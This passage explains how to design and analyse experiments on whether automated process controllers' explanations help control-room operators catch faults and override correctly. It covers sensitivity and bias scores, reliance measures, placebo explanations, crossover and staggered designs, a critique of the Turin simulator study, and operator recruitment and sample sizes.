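The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well operators tell faults from sound decisions, and it is zero if they cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is positive if operators are reluctant to override and negative if they are quick to override. Both formulas assume that the evidence operators perceive follows a normal distribution with the same spread in faulty and sound periods.

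In an invented example, operators face 20 faults and 20 sound periods of equal length in each condition.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Needless overrides | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions overall | 29 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Response bias, c | 0.58 | −0.08 |

Without explanations, H is 0.55 and F is 0.10. Their z values are 0.126 and −1.282, so d′ is 1.41 and c is 0.58. With explanations, H is 0.75 and F is 0.30, which gives z values of 0.674 and −0.524.

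With explanations, operators caught four more faults but were slightly worse at telling good decisions from bad. They had mainly become more willing to override. If they had kept their d′ of 1.41 and only become more willing to override, they would have caught the same 15 faults with between four and five needless overrides instead of six. Simply telling them to take over more readily might have worked as well as the explanations.

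If the 40 decisions in each condition are independent, the 0.21 fall in d′ has a standard error of about 0.64, so it could easily be due to chance. An experimenter with these results could report no sign of an improvement, but could not conclude that the explanations had harmed operators' judgement.

The formulas don't give usable scores when an operator catches every fault or makes no needless overrides, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts: faults caught, faults missed, needless overrides, and sound periods left alone. An operator who catches 20 of 20 faults then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976. The experimenters should apply the correction to every operator, including those whose scores don't need it.

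Control-room work also doesn't divide naturally into trials, so experimenters have to split the session into periods in advance and put the automated controller back in charge at the start of each one. Otherwise, an operator who took over needlessly at 10:00 and was still in manual control at 10:20 could not take over in response to a fault that began at 10:15.

### Why agreement with the controller is a poor measure

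Studies of decision aids often report how frequently people follow the system's advice, but this doesn't show whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI's advice, and eight measured how often people changed their minds after seeing it.

In the example, operators left the controller in charge in 27 of 40 periods without explanations and in 19 of 40 with them. The fall could be read as a loss of confidence or as healthy scepticism. These totals don't show whether operators intervened at the right times, because a perfect operator would have left the controller in charge in 20 periods, and someone deciding by coin toss could have done the same.

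The usual alternative is to measure appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A newer version of this approach asks people for their own decision first, then shows them the system's, and calculates two percentages:

- *Relative AI reliance* uses the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right decision.
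- *Relative self-reliance* uses the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right decision.

For the column, operators might write down where they would put the feed valve before they see the controller's choice. An operator who adopted the controller's setting in seven of the ten cases where it was better, and kept their own in four of the eight cases where theirs was better, would score 70% and 50%. These percentages omit cases where the operator and the controller agreed from the start, so operators get no credit for agreeing by coincidence. However, a real controller acts without waiting, and writing down a decision first makes operators think each case through, which they may not do on shift. Twenty of the 22 experiments also tested lay people or crowd workers rather than people who knew the job.

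*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual definition because it can lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with an AI aid do worse than the AI alone, researchers may conclude that they rely on it too little. But a count of individual mistakes may show that most of the losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Both results can occur when people follow the AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions. The paper therefore separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, and measures both by how serious the mistakes are.

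### Giving errors a cost

Suppose operators lose two points for each missed fault and one for each needless override. Without explanations, they lose 20 points: 18 for nine missed faults and 2 for two needless overrides. With explanations, they lose 16.

A simplified version of Guo and colleagues' method splits these losses into points lost by overriding too often or too seldom and points lost by choosing the wrong moments. It assumes that the screens contain enough information to judge every period correctly. Without explanations, the operators made 13 overrides. Even if all 13 had been in faulty periods, they would have missed seven faults, so 14 of the 20 points they lost came from overriding too seldom and the other 6 from choosing the wrong moments. With explanations, they made 21 overrides, which at best would have caught all 20 faults with one needless override, for a loss of 1 point.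 The other 15 points they lost came from choosing the wrong moments.

Guo and colleagues also compare people with a baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the human's own judgement. In the override task, an operator who always took over would lose 20 points, as many as the group without explanations. If the penalty for a missed fault were ten points, this strategy would still lose 20, while the two groups would lose 92 and 56. Operators paid by their score could then earn the most by ignoring the screens, so it is best to check the scoring for such strategies before the study.

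Real faults are far rarer than one period in two. If p is the share of periods with a fault, and a missed fault costs k times as much as a needless override, the expected costs per period are

without explanations: 0.45·p·k + 0.10·(1 − p)

with explanations: 0.25·p·k + 0.30·(1 − p)

The explanations reduce the total cost only if k is greater than (1 − p)/p. In the experiment, where half the periods have a fault, a missed fault only has to cost more than a needless override. In a plant where one period in 100 has a fault, a missed fault has to cost more than 99 times as much as a needless override. That is possible when a missed fault can stop production, but unlikely when it only wastes steam. The calculation also assumes that operators override at the same rates in the plant as in the experiment, but they would probably be slower to override a controller that hardly ever fails.

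Experimenters can get realistic costs from the simulator by running each period with and without an override and comparing lost production, off-specification product, energy use and time outside limits. This also shows which faults matter. Missing a fault that costs €200 should count less than missing one that shuts down the plant.

### Takeover times when some operators never take over

An operator who never catches a fault has no takeover time, and leaving such operators out of the analysis can make a helpful explanation look harmful. In another invented example, ten operators in each condition have 15 minutes to catch a fault.

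| | Takeover times in seconds | Never took over | Average of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 150, 180, 210, 240, 270 | 5 | 210 |
| With explanations | 120, 150, 180, 210, 240, 480, 540, 600 | 2 | 315 |

At every point, at least as many operators had taken over in the group with explanations as in the group without. Their average takeover time was still 105 seconds longer, because it included three slow operators who caught a fault they might otherwise have missed.

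Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for the time until death or relapse, avoids this mistake. It treats an operator who has not taken over after 15 minutes as someone whose takeover time is longer than 15 minutes. The share of operators who still have the controller in charge at time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · …

with one term for each takeover time up to t. Here n is the number of operators who had not yet taken over just before that moment, and d is the number who did so at that moment. Without explanations, S falls from 1 to 0.9 at 150 seconds and reaches 0.5 at 270 seconds. With explanations, it reaches 0.5 at 240 seconds and ends at 0.2. The median takeover is therefore 30 seconds earlier with explanations.

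Researchers on automated driving already use survival analysis for takeovers, as in *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* (2025). When each operator faces several faults, the model also has to allow for some people being quicker than others. One version is

log T = a + b·E + u + e

where T is the takeover time, E is 1 with explanations and 0 without, u is the operator's usual quickness or slowness, and e is the remaining variation. If eᵇ is 0.8 (with e here the base of natural logarithms), explanations shorten takeover times by 20%. This model assumes that everyone would take over eventually. If some operators never would, the share who caught the fault needs reporting alongside it.

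Operators who take over when an alarm sounds, as at Nanjing, may not have noticed the fault themselves. The main analysis should therefore end at the alarm and count only operators who have taken over by then as having caught the fault unaided. If the plant shuts down before the operator takes over, the experimenters should record a failure to intervene rather than drop the run as incomplete.

### Scoring the recovery

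Taking over early is of little use if the operator then makes the plant's condition worse. Yang and colleagues score each run from 0 to 100 on plant safety, product purity, completion time and energy use. This single score reflects both when the operator took over and how well they recovered the plant. Operators who took over later started from a worse plant state and had less time left, so a lower score did not necessarily mean poorer manual control.

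Experimenters can test recovery separately by loading the same disturbed plant state for every operator and handing over control immediately. They can then compare each run with an expert's. If operators with explanations take over earlier in the override task but recover the plant no better from the same starting state, the explanations helped them intervene but did not improve their control of the plant.

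Manzey and colleagues separately measured how long students took to send the correct repair order and how long oxygen stayed outside its target range during a fault. At the end of the session, all the students worked without a decision aid. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at controlling oxygen than at the start, while those whose aids had left the repairs to them had improved. The speed and accuracy of their diagnoses showed no such difference, so measuring only diagnosis would have missed the effect.

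Measuring only the time outside the target range treats small and large deviations alike. For the column, ten minutes at 41 mbar would count as worse than three minutes at 45 mbar, although the column may be much closer to flooding at 45. Adding up the excess over time gives 10 mbar-minutes for the first and 15 for the second. If crossing a particular limit shuts down the plant, neither measure is complete, and shutdowns should also be counted separately.

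Recovery also includes deciding when to return control to the automation. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, participants switched to manual. But when disturbances affected their manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Taking over needlessly for two minutes does much less harm than never returning control, so the log should record how long each override lasted as well as when it began.

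## Comparing conditions to isolate the explanation's effect

If operators with a new display catch more planted faults than operators without it, the information on the display may have helped them. An earlier warning, a message that drew their eyes to the right valve, or the belief that they had help may also have made the difference. What the other operators see determines which of these causes the experimenters can rule out.

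### Four conditions

An experiment on the distillation column could have one group of operators set the feed valve by hand and three other groups supervise the controller. One supervising group would see no explanation, one would see an explanation, and one would see uninformative text of the same length as the explanation.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Controller alone against manual control | Does automation run the plant better? |
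| Explanation against controller alone | Does adding the display help, for whatever reason? |
| Explanation against uninformative text | Does the information in the explanation help? |
| Uninformative text against controller alone | What do extra reading and the expectation of help do by themselves? |

Operators in the manual group have no controller to override, so experimenters can compare them with the others only on results such as lost production and time outside limits.

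In an invented example, operators make the right decision in 60% of cases with the controller alone, 57% with uninformative text and 67% with explanations. The information in the explanations raises accuracy by ten percentage points, but installing the display raises it by only seven, because reading takes time. A researcher who wants to know whether operators use the controller's reasons should therefore compare explanations with uninformative text, while a manager deciding whether to buy the display should compare them with the controller alone.

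*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) describes an experiment in which people made decisions about pictures of food under three conditions: no AI, AI recommendations alone, and recommendations with explanations. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of the advice from the effect of explaining it. But no group read uninformative text, so the experiment can't distinguish whether any effect of the explanations came from their content or from having something extra to look at.

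### Placebo explanations

People can do better just because they think AI is helping them. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a similar method, in which researchers told people that a system was adapting a task to them but never changed the task's difficulty.

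Operators who receive "AI explanations" might try harder or feel more confident than operators who receive nothing. Experimenters can control for this by showing the comparison group uninformative text, provided they describe both displays in the same words, for example as "messages about the controller".

For the feed cut, the two messages might be:

- *Explanation:* The controller cut the feed because lighter material is coming. Without the cut, the pressure drop would peak at 42 mbar, above the 40 mbar limit.
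- *Placebo:* The controller read the column's instruments and updated its forecast. It then chose a new position for the feed valve, which it will review at the next step.

The placebo is a true statement, about as long as the explanation, that applies equally to any move. It should appear in the same place and at the same time as the explanation would. An explanation borrowed from another move would be a poor placebo because it would mislead operators and so make the real explanation look better than it is.

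Experimenters can check a placebo by giving a comprehension test to a few people who have read it and a few who have read nothing. The two groups should score the same. It is harder to keep operators reading the placebo, because they soon notice that it is useless. By the second hour, the placebo group may be working as if it had no display, so the log of what operators opened is as important for the placebo as for the explanation.

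*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a placebo comparison in which language models, not people, judged the cases. The models were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, 47.9% with real ones and 45.8% with placebos. These differences could be due to chance. Average confidence rose slightly with both real explanations and placebos. The results don't show how operators would behave, but they illustrate why a placebo is useful. Without it, a reader might have attributed the entire 2.9-point difference between real explanations and none to the explanations' content.

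### Randomising people or crews

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the keenest or most experienced operators will all end up in the same group. With few operators, it is safer to pair people of similar experience and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joins which group.

Operators who work as a crew talk to each other. If one of them reads that the controller is protecting the pressure-drop limit and says so aloud, everyone at the desk has had the explanation. The experimenters then have to assign whole crews, at the cost of precision. People in a crew tend to perform alike, so each additional member contributes less new information. The number of operators has to grow by the factor

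1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the crew size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between crews. With crews of four and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 40 operators in ten crews are worth about 21 independent ones.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, every operator works both with and without the explanation, and half of them start with it. Differences in skill between operators then largely cancel out. If r is the correlation between an operator's scores in the two conditions, a crossover needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a comparison of separate groups, or a fifth as many when r is 0.6.

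Testing each operator both with and without explanations requires fewer operators than testing separate groups, but it assumes that they return to their original state between sessions, and they can't unlearn how a controller works. Suppose operators score 50% without explanations and 70% with them, everyone gains 5 points from practice by the second session, and those who lose the explanations keep half of the benefit. If half the operators start in each condition, the measured effect averages 15 points instead of 20.

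| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without, then with | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| With, then without | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The measured benefit averages 15 points, although the true figure is 20. Using both orders removes the effect of practice but not that of retained knowledge. A week's break would not help much unless operators forgot what they had learned. Analysing only the first sessions gives the correct 20 points but loses the advantage of the crossover.

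Crossovers suit questions such as how fast operators can read two layouts of the same explanation. They work poorly for comprehension tests unless the second session uses a different controller whose rules operators could not have learned in the first session.

Each operator also needs two different scenarios, because the same fault won't surprise anyone twice. The scenarios should match in the size of the fault, the time available to correct it and the number of alarms, and operators in a pilot test without explanations should catch both faults about equally often. One scenario may still turn out harder, so equal numbers of operators should complete scenarios X and Y in each of four orders: X with the explanation then Y without, X without then Y with, and the same two orders starting with Y. This keeps a harder scenario from counting against one display.

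### The formaldehyde plant study

The largest set of published results from one control-room simulator in this area comes from a study in Turin, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024). In the study, 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them deliberate nuisances. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23 and gave each group more support than the one before.

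| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All white | On paper | No |
| Ranked alarms | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| AI | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, all participants faced the same three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and its backup started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, which the participant had to keep safe until minute 18 while a field operator made repairs. Because the order was fixed, the difficulty of the last fault cannot be separated from the effects of tiredness or practice, but this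 limitation applies equally to all four groups.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), the AI's advice began with a probabilistic model of the plant. The model checked for contradictory readings, inferred the fault, forecast the next ten minutes and chose the actions with the highest expected value. For the tank fault, it recommended switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A learned controller then narrowed that range to 5.6. If the controller's value had fallen outside the recommended range, the panel would have displayed only the range.

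#### Performance, workload and awareness

The study comes closest to testing an explanation when it compares the AI group to the group with on-screen procedures. The AI group switched the failed system to manual much sooner.

| Fault | Average time to switch, without AI | With AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
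| Reactor cooling | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

The AI group also completed the main corrective action for the nitrogen supply sooner, in an average of 155 seconds compared with 361. Its overall performance was better on the two tank faults but not on the reactor fault. For the tank faults, the study ranked participants by recovery time and rated the slower half "poor", so the rating measures relative speed and not whether anyone performed well enough.

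For the reactor fault, the "response time" was 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues treat shorter times as better, but *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines this measure for the reactor fault as survival time, which should be as long as possible. If both papers used the same definition, the AI group did slightly worse.

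Workload hardly changed with the AI. Of the six ratings on the standard NASA workload questionnaire, only frustration was significantly lower, and the total score did not differ. Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the AI reduced workload, citing lower frustration and a lower heart rate, although the heart-rate difference was borderline significant.

Participants' ratings of their own awareness (SART) did not differ either, but the AI group scored significantly lower overall when researchers questioned participants during the run (SPAM). Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the procedures understood the situation better, and that the AI group relied too heavily on the AI's advice.

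Differences in question wording may explain part of this drop. Amazu and colleagues list different wording for the AI group in two of the three questions. Other participants had to say which alarm to check first and why, while the AI group's version was "What is the AI decision support system about?" The researchers scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5, presumably knowing which participants had the AI. The last question, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, was the same for everyone. It appears to correspond to the "intervention" score, which was also significantly lower with the AI, so different wording probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

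*Managing the unexpected* analyses logs from 87 of the participants to test the other forms of support. Ranking the alarms by colour reduced errors on the reactor fault, the only fault with a flood of alarms. Moving procedures from paper to the screen sped up responses to the first fault but otherwise changed little. The comparison of ranked and unranked alarms involved 31 statistical tests, seven of which were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is unclear which.

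#### Why the study can't isolate an explanation

The AI panel gave one group a diagnosis, a list of actions, an exact setting and a warning of possible consequences. It could give this advice before any alarm sounded, and a box blinked when the advice changed. The other group had none of this. A participant with the panel who switched to manual after 63 seconds may have understood the fault or just followed an instruction.

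To isolate the explanation's effect, the study would have needed a group that received the same recommendations at the same moments without the reasons. It also gave participants no wrong advice to reject. A follow-up analysis, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), treats the learned controller's suggestions as ideal and measures how far participants strayed from them, so a participant who followed every suggestion without question would score best.

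#### A redesign

A study with the same simulator and number of people could test the effect of an explanation directly. All participants would get ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. In three of the four groups, the AI would set the nitrogen flow itself, and participants could override it.

| Group | Who sets the nitrogen flow | Text on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Participant | None |
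| AI alone | AI | Nitrogen flow set to 5.6 m³/h |
| AI with placebo | AI | The same line, then: The system has read the tank's instruments and compared several settings. It will check them again soon. |
| AI with explanation | AI | The same line, then: The tank's pressure control has failed and pressure is falling. A flow of 4 to 7 m³/h should restore it. |

Some runs would include a pressure transmitter that reads too low, causing the AI to add nitrogen to a tank that doesn't need it. A second gauge would show the true pressure. Participants would face the scenarios in different orders and answer the same awareness questions. Scorers would not know which panel each participant had seen. The experimenters would also assign people to groups at random, whereas Amazu and colleagues report randomising participants within groups by time of day.

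With 23 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, about 0.83 standard deviations. The AI's effect on reaction time was that large, but the effect of a one-sentence explanation may well be smaller. Using only the placebo and explanation groups, with 46 people in each, would lower the detectable difference to about 0.58 standard deviations.

### Four effects that change with use

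Each participant in Turin used the AI for less than an hour, too briefly to show how its effect changes as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed such changes.

They define four estimands, meaning the exact effects a study sets out to estimate. The definitions concern an algorithm's recommendations, but they work equally well when the controller runs all the time and only its explanation is turned on and off. Suppose operators take an override test in week 8, and their results depend on when they had the explanation.

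| History | Right decisions in week 8 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% |
| Has it for the first time in week 8 | 56% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 70% |
| Had it in weeks 1 to 7, then lost it | 54% |

- The *global effect* compares having the explanation throughout with never having it: 70 − 60 = +10 points.
- The *immediate effect* compares having it for the first time with never having it: 56 − 60 = −4 points.
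- The *habituation effect* compares having it throughout with having it for the first time: 70 − 56 = +14 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares losing it after use with never having had it: 54 − 60 = −6 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Here, a one-day experiment would have found only the 4-point loss, and the plant might have rejected a display that produced a 10-point gain after two months. For this pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving people realistic training before they use the tool for real work, or making the design easier to learn.

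The opposite pattern, an immediate gain that shrinks with use, is harder to interpret. Operators may have started to accept whatever the controller does, or they may have stopped reading the explanations. These problems have different remedies, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. In a control room, the rates of missed faults and needless overrides would also help distinguish them. Operators who accept everything miss more faults and rarely override needlessly, while the results of those who stop reading should move back towards those of operators who had no explanation.

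### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects over time. Some people have the assistance throughout and some never have it. Others start without it and gain it at different dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at different dates. A study with three periods needs six schedules.

| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
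|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Off | Off | Off |
| Always | On | On | On |
| Early start | Off | On | On |
| Late start | Off | Off | On |
| Early stop | On | Off | Off |
| Late stop | On | On | Off |

In period 2, the early starters see the explanation for the first time. Comparing them with people who have not yet had it (the "never" and "late start" schedules) gives the immediate effect, and comparing the early stoppers with that same group gives the skilling effect. Because everyone takes the test in the same period, a change in the plant or in general experience affects all the schedules equally.

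The design needs many participants. A longer study assigns more of them to starting and stopping, which leaves fewer for estimating the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi advise considering a simple always-or-never comparison when participants are scarce.

A cheaper-looking alternative is to show or hide the explanation at random for each decision. But an operator who sees it half the time builds up only half the habit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more inclined to agree with the algorithm as they use it. After many decisions, the estimate of the global effect is then wrong by

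−(1 − p)·(2μ − 1)·β

where p is the share of decisions with assistance, μ is the share of recommendations that are right, and β is the most that habit can add to the rate of agreement. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the experiment understates the benefit by 8 percentage points.

An unbiased design can still give a less accurate estimate when the study has too few people. In their simulations of this model, the staggered design had the lower overall error only with more than about 175 people when β was 0.2, and more than about 830 when it was 0.1. Few plants have that many operators. A smaller study could show explanations on four schedules (never, always, only during the final test, and always except during the final test), which is enough to estimate the four effects on one date. With 40 operators, each group would have ten people, so the study could detect only large effects.

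Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial. Experimenters who use a language model to write explanations should therefore freeze its version and settings, or they will confuse changes in the software with changes in the operators.

### When operators lose the explanation

The skilling effect matters in a control room because displays fail, sometimes during upsets that the controller handles badly. Operators who lose the explanations after eight weeks of use may perform better than if they had never seen them, because they have learned the controller's rules, or worse, because they no longer check the gauges themselves.

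Operators who received explanations are best compared with colleagues who also had eight weeks to watch the controller but received none. Comparing the operators with their own week 1 scores would not isolate the explanations' effect, because they could also have improved by watching the controller.

The same operators can gain knowledge and become worse at intervening. Suppose that, with the display off, operators who previously had explanations answer 70% of questions about the controller correctly and catch 45% of planted faults, while operators who never had explanations answer 60% correctly and catch 55%. The skilling effect is then +10 percentage points for knowledge and −10 for intervention. An experimenter who ran only the comprehension test would report that the explanations had left operators better prepared.

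How the experimenters remove the explanation also affects the result. If the panel goes blank without warning, operators may spend the first minutes waiting for it to return, as they might in a real failure. If the experimenters announce the change beforehand, they measure the loss of the information without the surprise. Either way, they should analyze the first fault after the change separately, as in any override task.

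### Did better knowledge cause better intervention?

An explanation may raise both comprehension scores and the number of correct overrides without the better comprehension causing the extra overrides. Statisticians use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the explanation's effect on overrides comes from improved knowledge.

Experience can make operators both more knowledgeable and better at intervening, so a correlation between knowledge and successful intervention doesn't show that one improves the other. Suppose that 80% of 40 experienced operators pass the comprehension test and 80% catch the fault, while both figures are 40% for 40 newer operators. Suppose also that within each group, passing the test makes no difference to the chance of catching the fault. Across all 80 operators, 32 of the 48 who pass the test catch the fault (67%), compared with 16 of the 32 who fail (50%),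 a 17-point difference due entirely to experience.

This mistake is easy to make with the Turin data. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as more explainable also had higher awareness scores, and they write that understanding the AI "yields increased situational awareness". But participants rated the AI after all three scenarios, once they had answered the awareness questions, so those who had followed events well may have found the advice easier to understand. Participants also chose whether to follow the AI or the procedures, and those with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures, so comparing the two groups partly compares people with different levels of experience.

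Randomising the explanation doesn't fully solve the problem. It shows fairly that the explanation raised knowledge and that it raised correct overrides, but the explanation could also have drawn attention to a valve or made operators more willing to step in. The usual statistical method fits two equations:

K = a₀ + a·E + error

Y = b₀ + c·E + b·K + error

Here E is 1 with the explanation and 0 without, K is the knowledge score and Y is the override score. The product a·b is the explanation's effect on Y through knowledge, and c is the rest of its effect. The experimenters randomised E, so a is a reliable estimate of the explanation's effect on knowledge. They did not randomise K, so b also reflects differences in operators' experience, ability and effort. Adding years of experience to the second equation helps only to the extent that years track these differences.

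A better approach is to teach a random half of the operators the controller's rules in a class beforehand, then give a random half of each group the explanation. Suppose the explanation raises correct overrides from 50% to 65% among operators who didn't take the class, but only from 65% to 67% among those who did. That would suggest the explanation works mainly by teaching the rules. If it added 15 points in both groups, it would probably be working in some other way.

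Experimenters can also vary which moves are explained to each operator. Half the operators would see explanations of moves that protect the pressure-drop limit and placebo text for moves that protect product purity. The other half would see the reverse. Everyone would then take the override test with all text switched off. If each operator does better on the type of move they saw explained, the difference can't be due to general ability or to a message that pointed to the valve during the test. Greater confidence about the familiar type of move could still contribute, so the test should include cases where the right decision is to leave the controller alone.

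Dividing the explanation's effect on correct overrides by its effect on knowledge gives a quick estimate of how much knowledge improves intervention. If the explanation raises knowledge by 30 points and correct overrides by 12, the estimate is 0.4 points of correct overrides per point of knowledge. This is valid only if the explanation affects overrides only through knowledge. Using the placebo group as the baseline makes that assumption more plausible, because both groups then have something to read and the same reason to expect help. But if reading the words "pressure drop" also led operators to check the right gauge, 0.4 overstates the effect of knowledge.

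## Recruiting and testing trained plant staff

An experiment on an automated controller's explanations should test people who run plants for a living, and a single unit employs few of them. A unit with five shift crews of three has 15 operators, some of whom will be on leave or decline to take part. Ulrich (2022), in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*, describes licensed nuclear operators as expensive and fully committed to their plants. Even research organisations that can afford their own simulators struggle to find enough participants.

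### Access and consent

| Obstacle | Workable remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Few qualified people per unit | Recruit from several sites with the same controller, and add instructors and former operators | Sites differ in displays and habits, and former operators may be out of practice |
| Shift work | Test everyone at the same point in the rota, never straight after a night shift, and pay for cover | Overtime, and a study that lasts months instead of weeks |
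| Full training calendars | Use an hour or two of a scheduled training day | Short sessions, with operators who expect faults |
| Simulators booked for licensing | Book evenings and weekends, or use a simpler simulator on a laptop | Instructors' overtime, or a less realistic plant |
| Safety rules that keep studies out of the control room | Run a simulator or replay plant data in a meeting room | Mistakes have no real consequences |
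| Commercial secrecy | Sign a research agreement, then rename instruments and rescale values before publishing | Legal work, and results that outsiders can't fully check |
| Fear that scores will reach a manager | Let outside researchers hold the names and give managers only group averages | The plant can't use the scores to retrain individuals |

Training days are often the easiest way to reach operators, and the researchers who interviewed LEAG's power plant operators used one. But attendance at training is usually compulsory, so operators may feel that the experiment is too. Experimenters can offer an alternative exercise of the same length, and keep managers from finding out who chose which.

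A research agreement can give researchers access to plant staff and still yield only a small sample. For *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI*, an agreement with a major US utility provided two licensed crews of three. The researchers learned a good deal about the design of the display, but two crews are far too few to estimate its effect on performance. The agreement should also specify, before the first session, whether the researchers may publish a result that embarrasses the plant or the controller's supplier.

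Former operators are easier to schedule. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes the Human Performance Test Facility, a research programme run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The programme added formerly licensed operators and other nuclear experts to the NRC's sources of data. The existing sources included experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and a database of training scenarios.

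Operators in a small group can often be identified even after their names are removed. In a unit with 15 operators, "a man with 31 years' experience" identifies one person, and the average for a crew of three comes close to revealing individual scores. Experimenters should report results for all the crews together and agree on who will delete the simulator's own recordings. They also need a plan for dangerous misunderstandings. They could tell the training department about any mistake that several operators made, without saying who made it.

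Planted faults complicate consent, because operators who know about them will look for them. The consent form can say that researchers will withhold some details until the end of the study, and they can then explain the faults to everyone. Until then, operators may tell each other about the faults at shift handover. Researchers can limit the effect on the results by giving crews different faults, testing the crews within a few days of one another and asking each operator after the test what they had already heard.

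### How many operators a study needs

For two separate groups of people tested alone, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect the study should be able to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a medium effect, conventionally 0.5, the formula gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises it to 64.

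If operators work in crews of three and scores within a crew correlate at 0.3, the crew formula from the previous section multiplies this number by 1 + (3 − 1) · 0.3 = 1.6. Each group then needs about 102 people, or 34 crews. If the study tests each person in both conditions and the two scores correlate at 0.6, it needs only about 27 people in total. The table also shows the simulator time required, assuming four-hour sessions and eight hours of simulator availability a day.

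| Design | People in total | Simulator days | Hours of operators' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, tested alone | 128 | 64 | 512 |
| Separate groups, crews of three | 204 (68 crews) | 34 | 816 |
| Each person in both conditions, tested alone | 27 | 27 | 216 |

Testing operators in crews takes fewer simulator days than testing them individually, but it takes more of the operators' time, which is usually harder to get. Testing everyone in both conditions needs by far the fewest resources of any design when knowledge retained from the first condition won't distort the results of the second.

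If all 15 operators from the example unit were split into separate groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. Testing all 15 in both conditions would lower that minimum to about 0.7. Both figures assume that the operators work alone.

If the members of each crew have to work together, the five crews give five independent results, regardless of how many operators take part. Suppose each crew works once with explanations and once without. If the explanations made no difference, the chance of all five crews changing in the same direction would be 2 · (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. A simple test that counts only the direction of each change therefore can't reach the 5% threshold with five crews, even if all five do better with explanations. It can with six crews, because the chance falls to about 3%.

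Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by having a researcher play the other members of the crew. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* that controlled comparisons are difficult because real operators can take many routes to a successful outcome. In several of the NRC facility's experiments, a researcher therefore acted as the senior operator. With a scripted supervisor, each participant counts as a separate result, and the number of participants needed per group falls from 102 to 64. But the experimenters can no longer observe conversations in which a colleague might question the explanation or point out the failed gauge.

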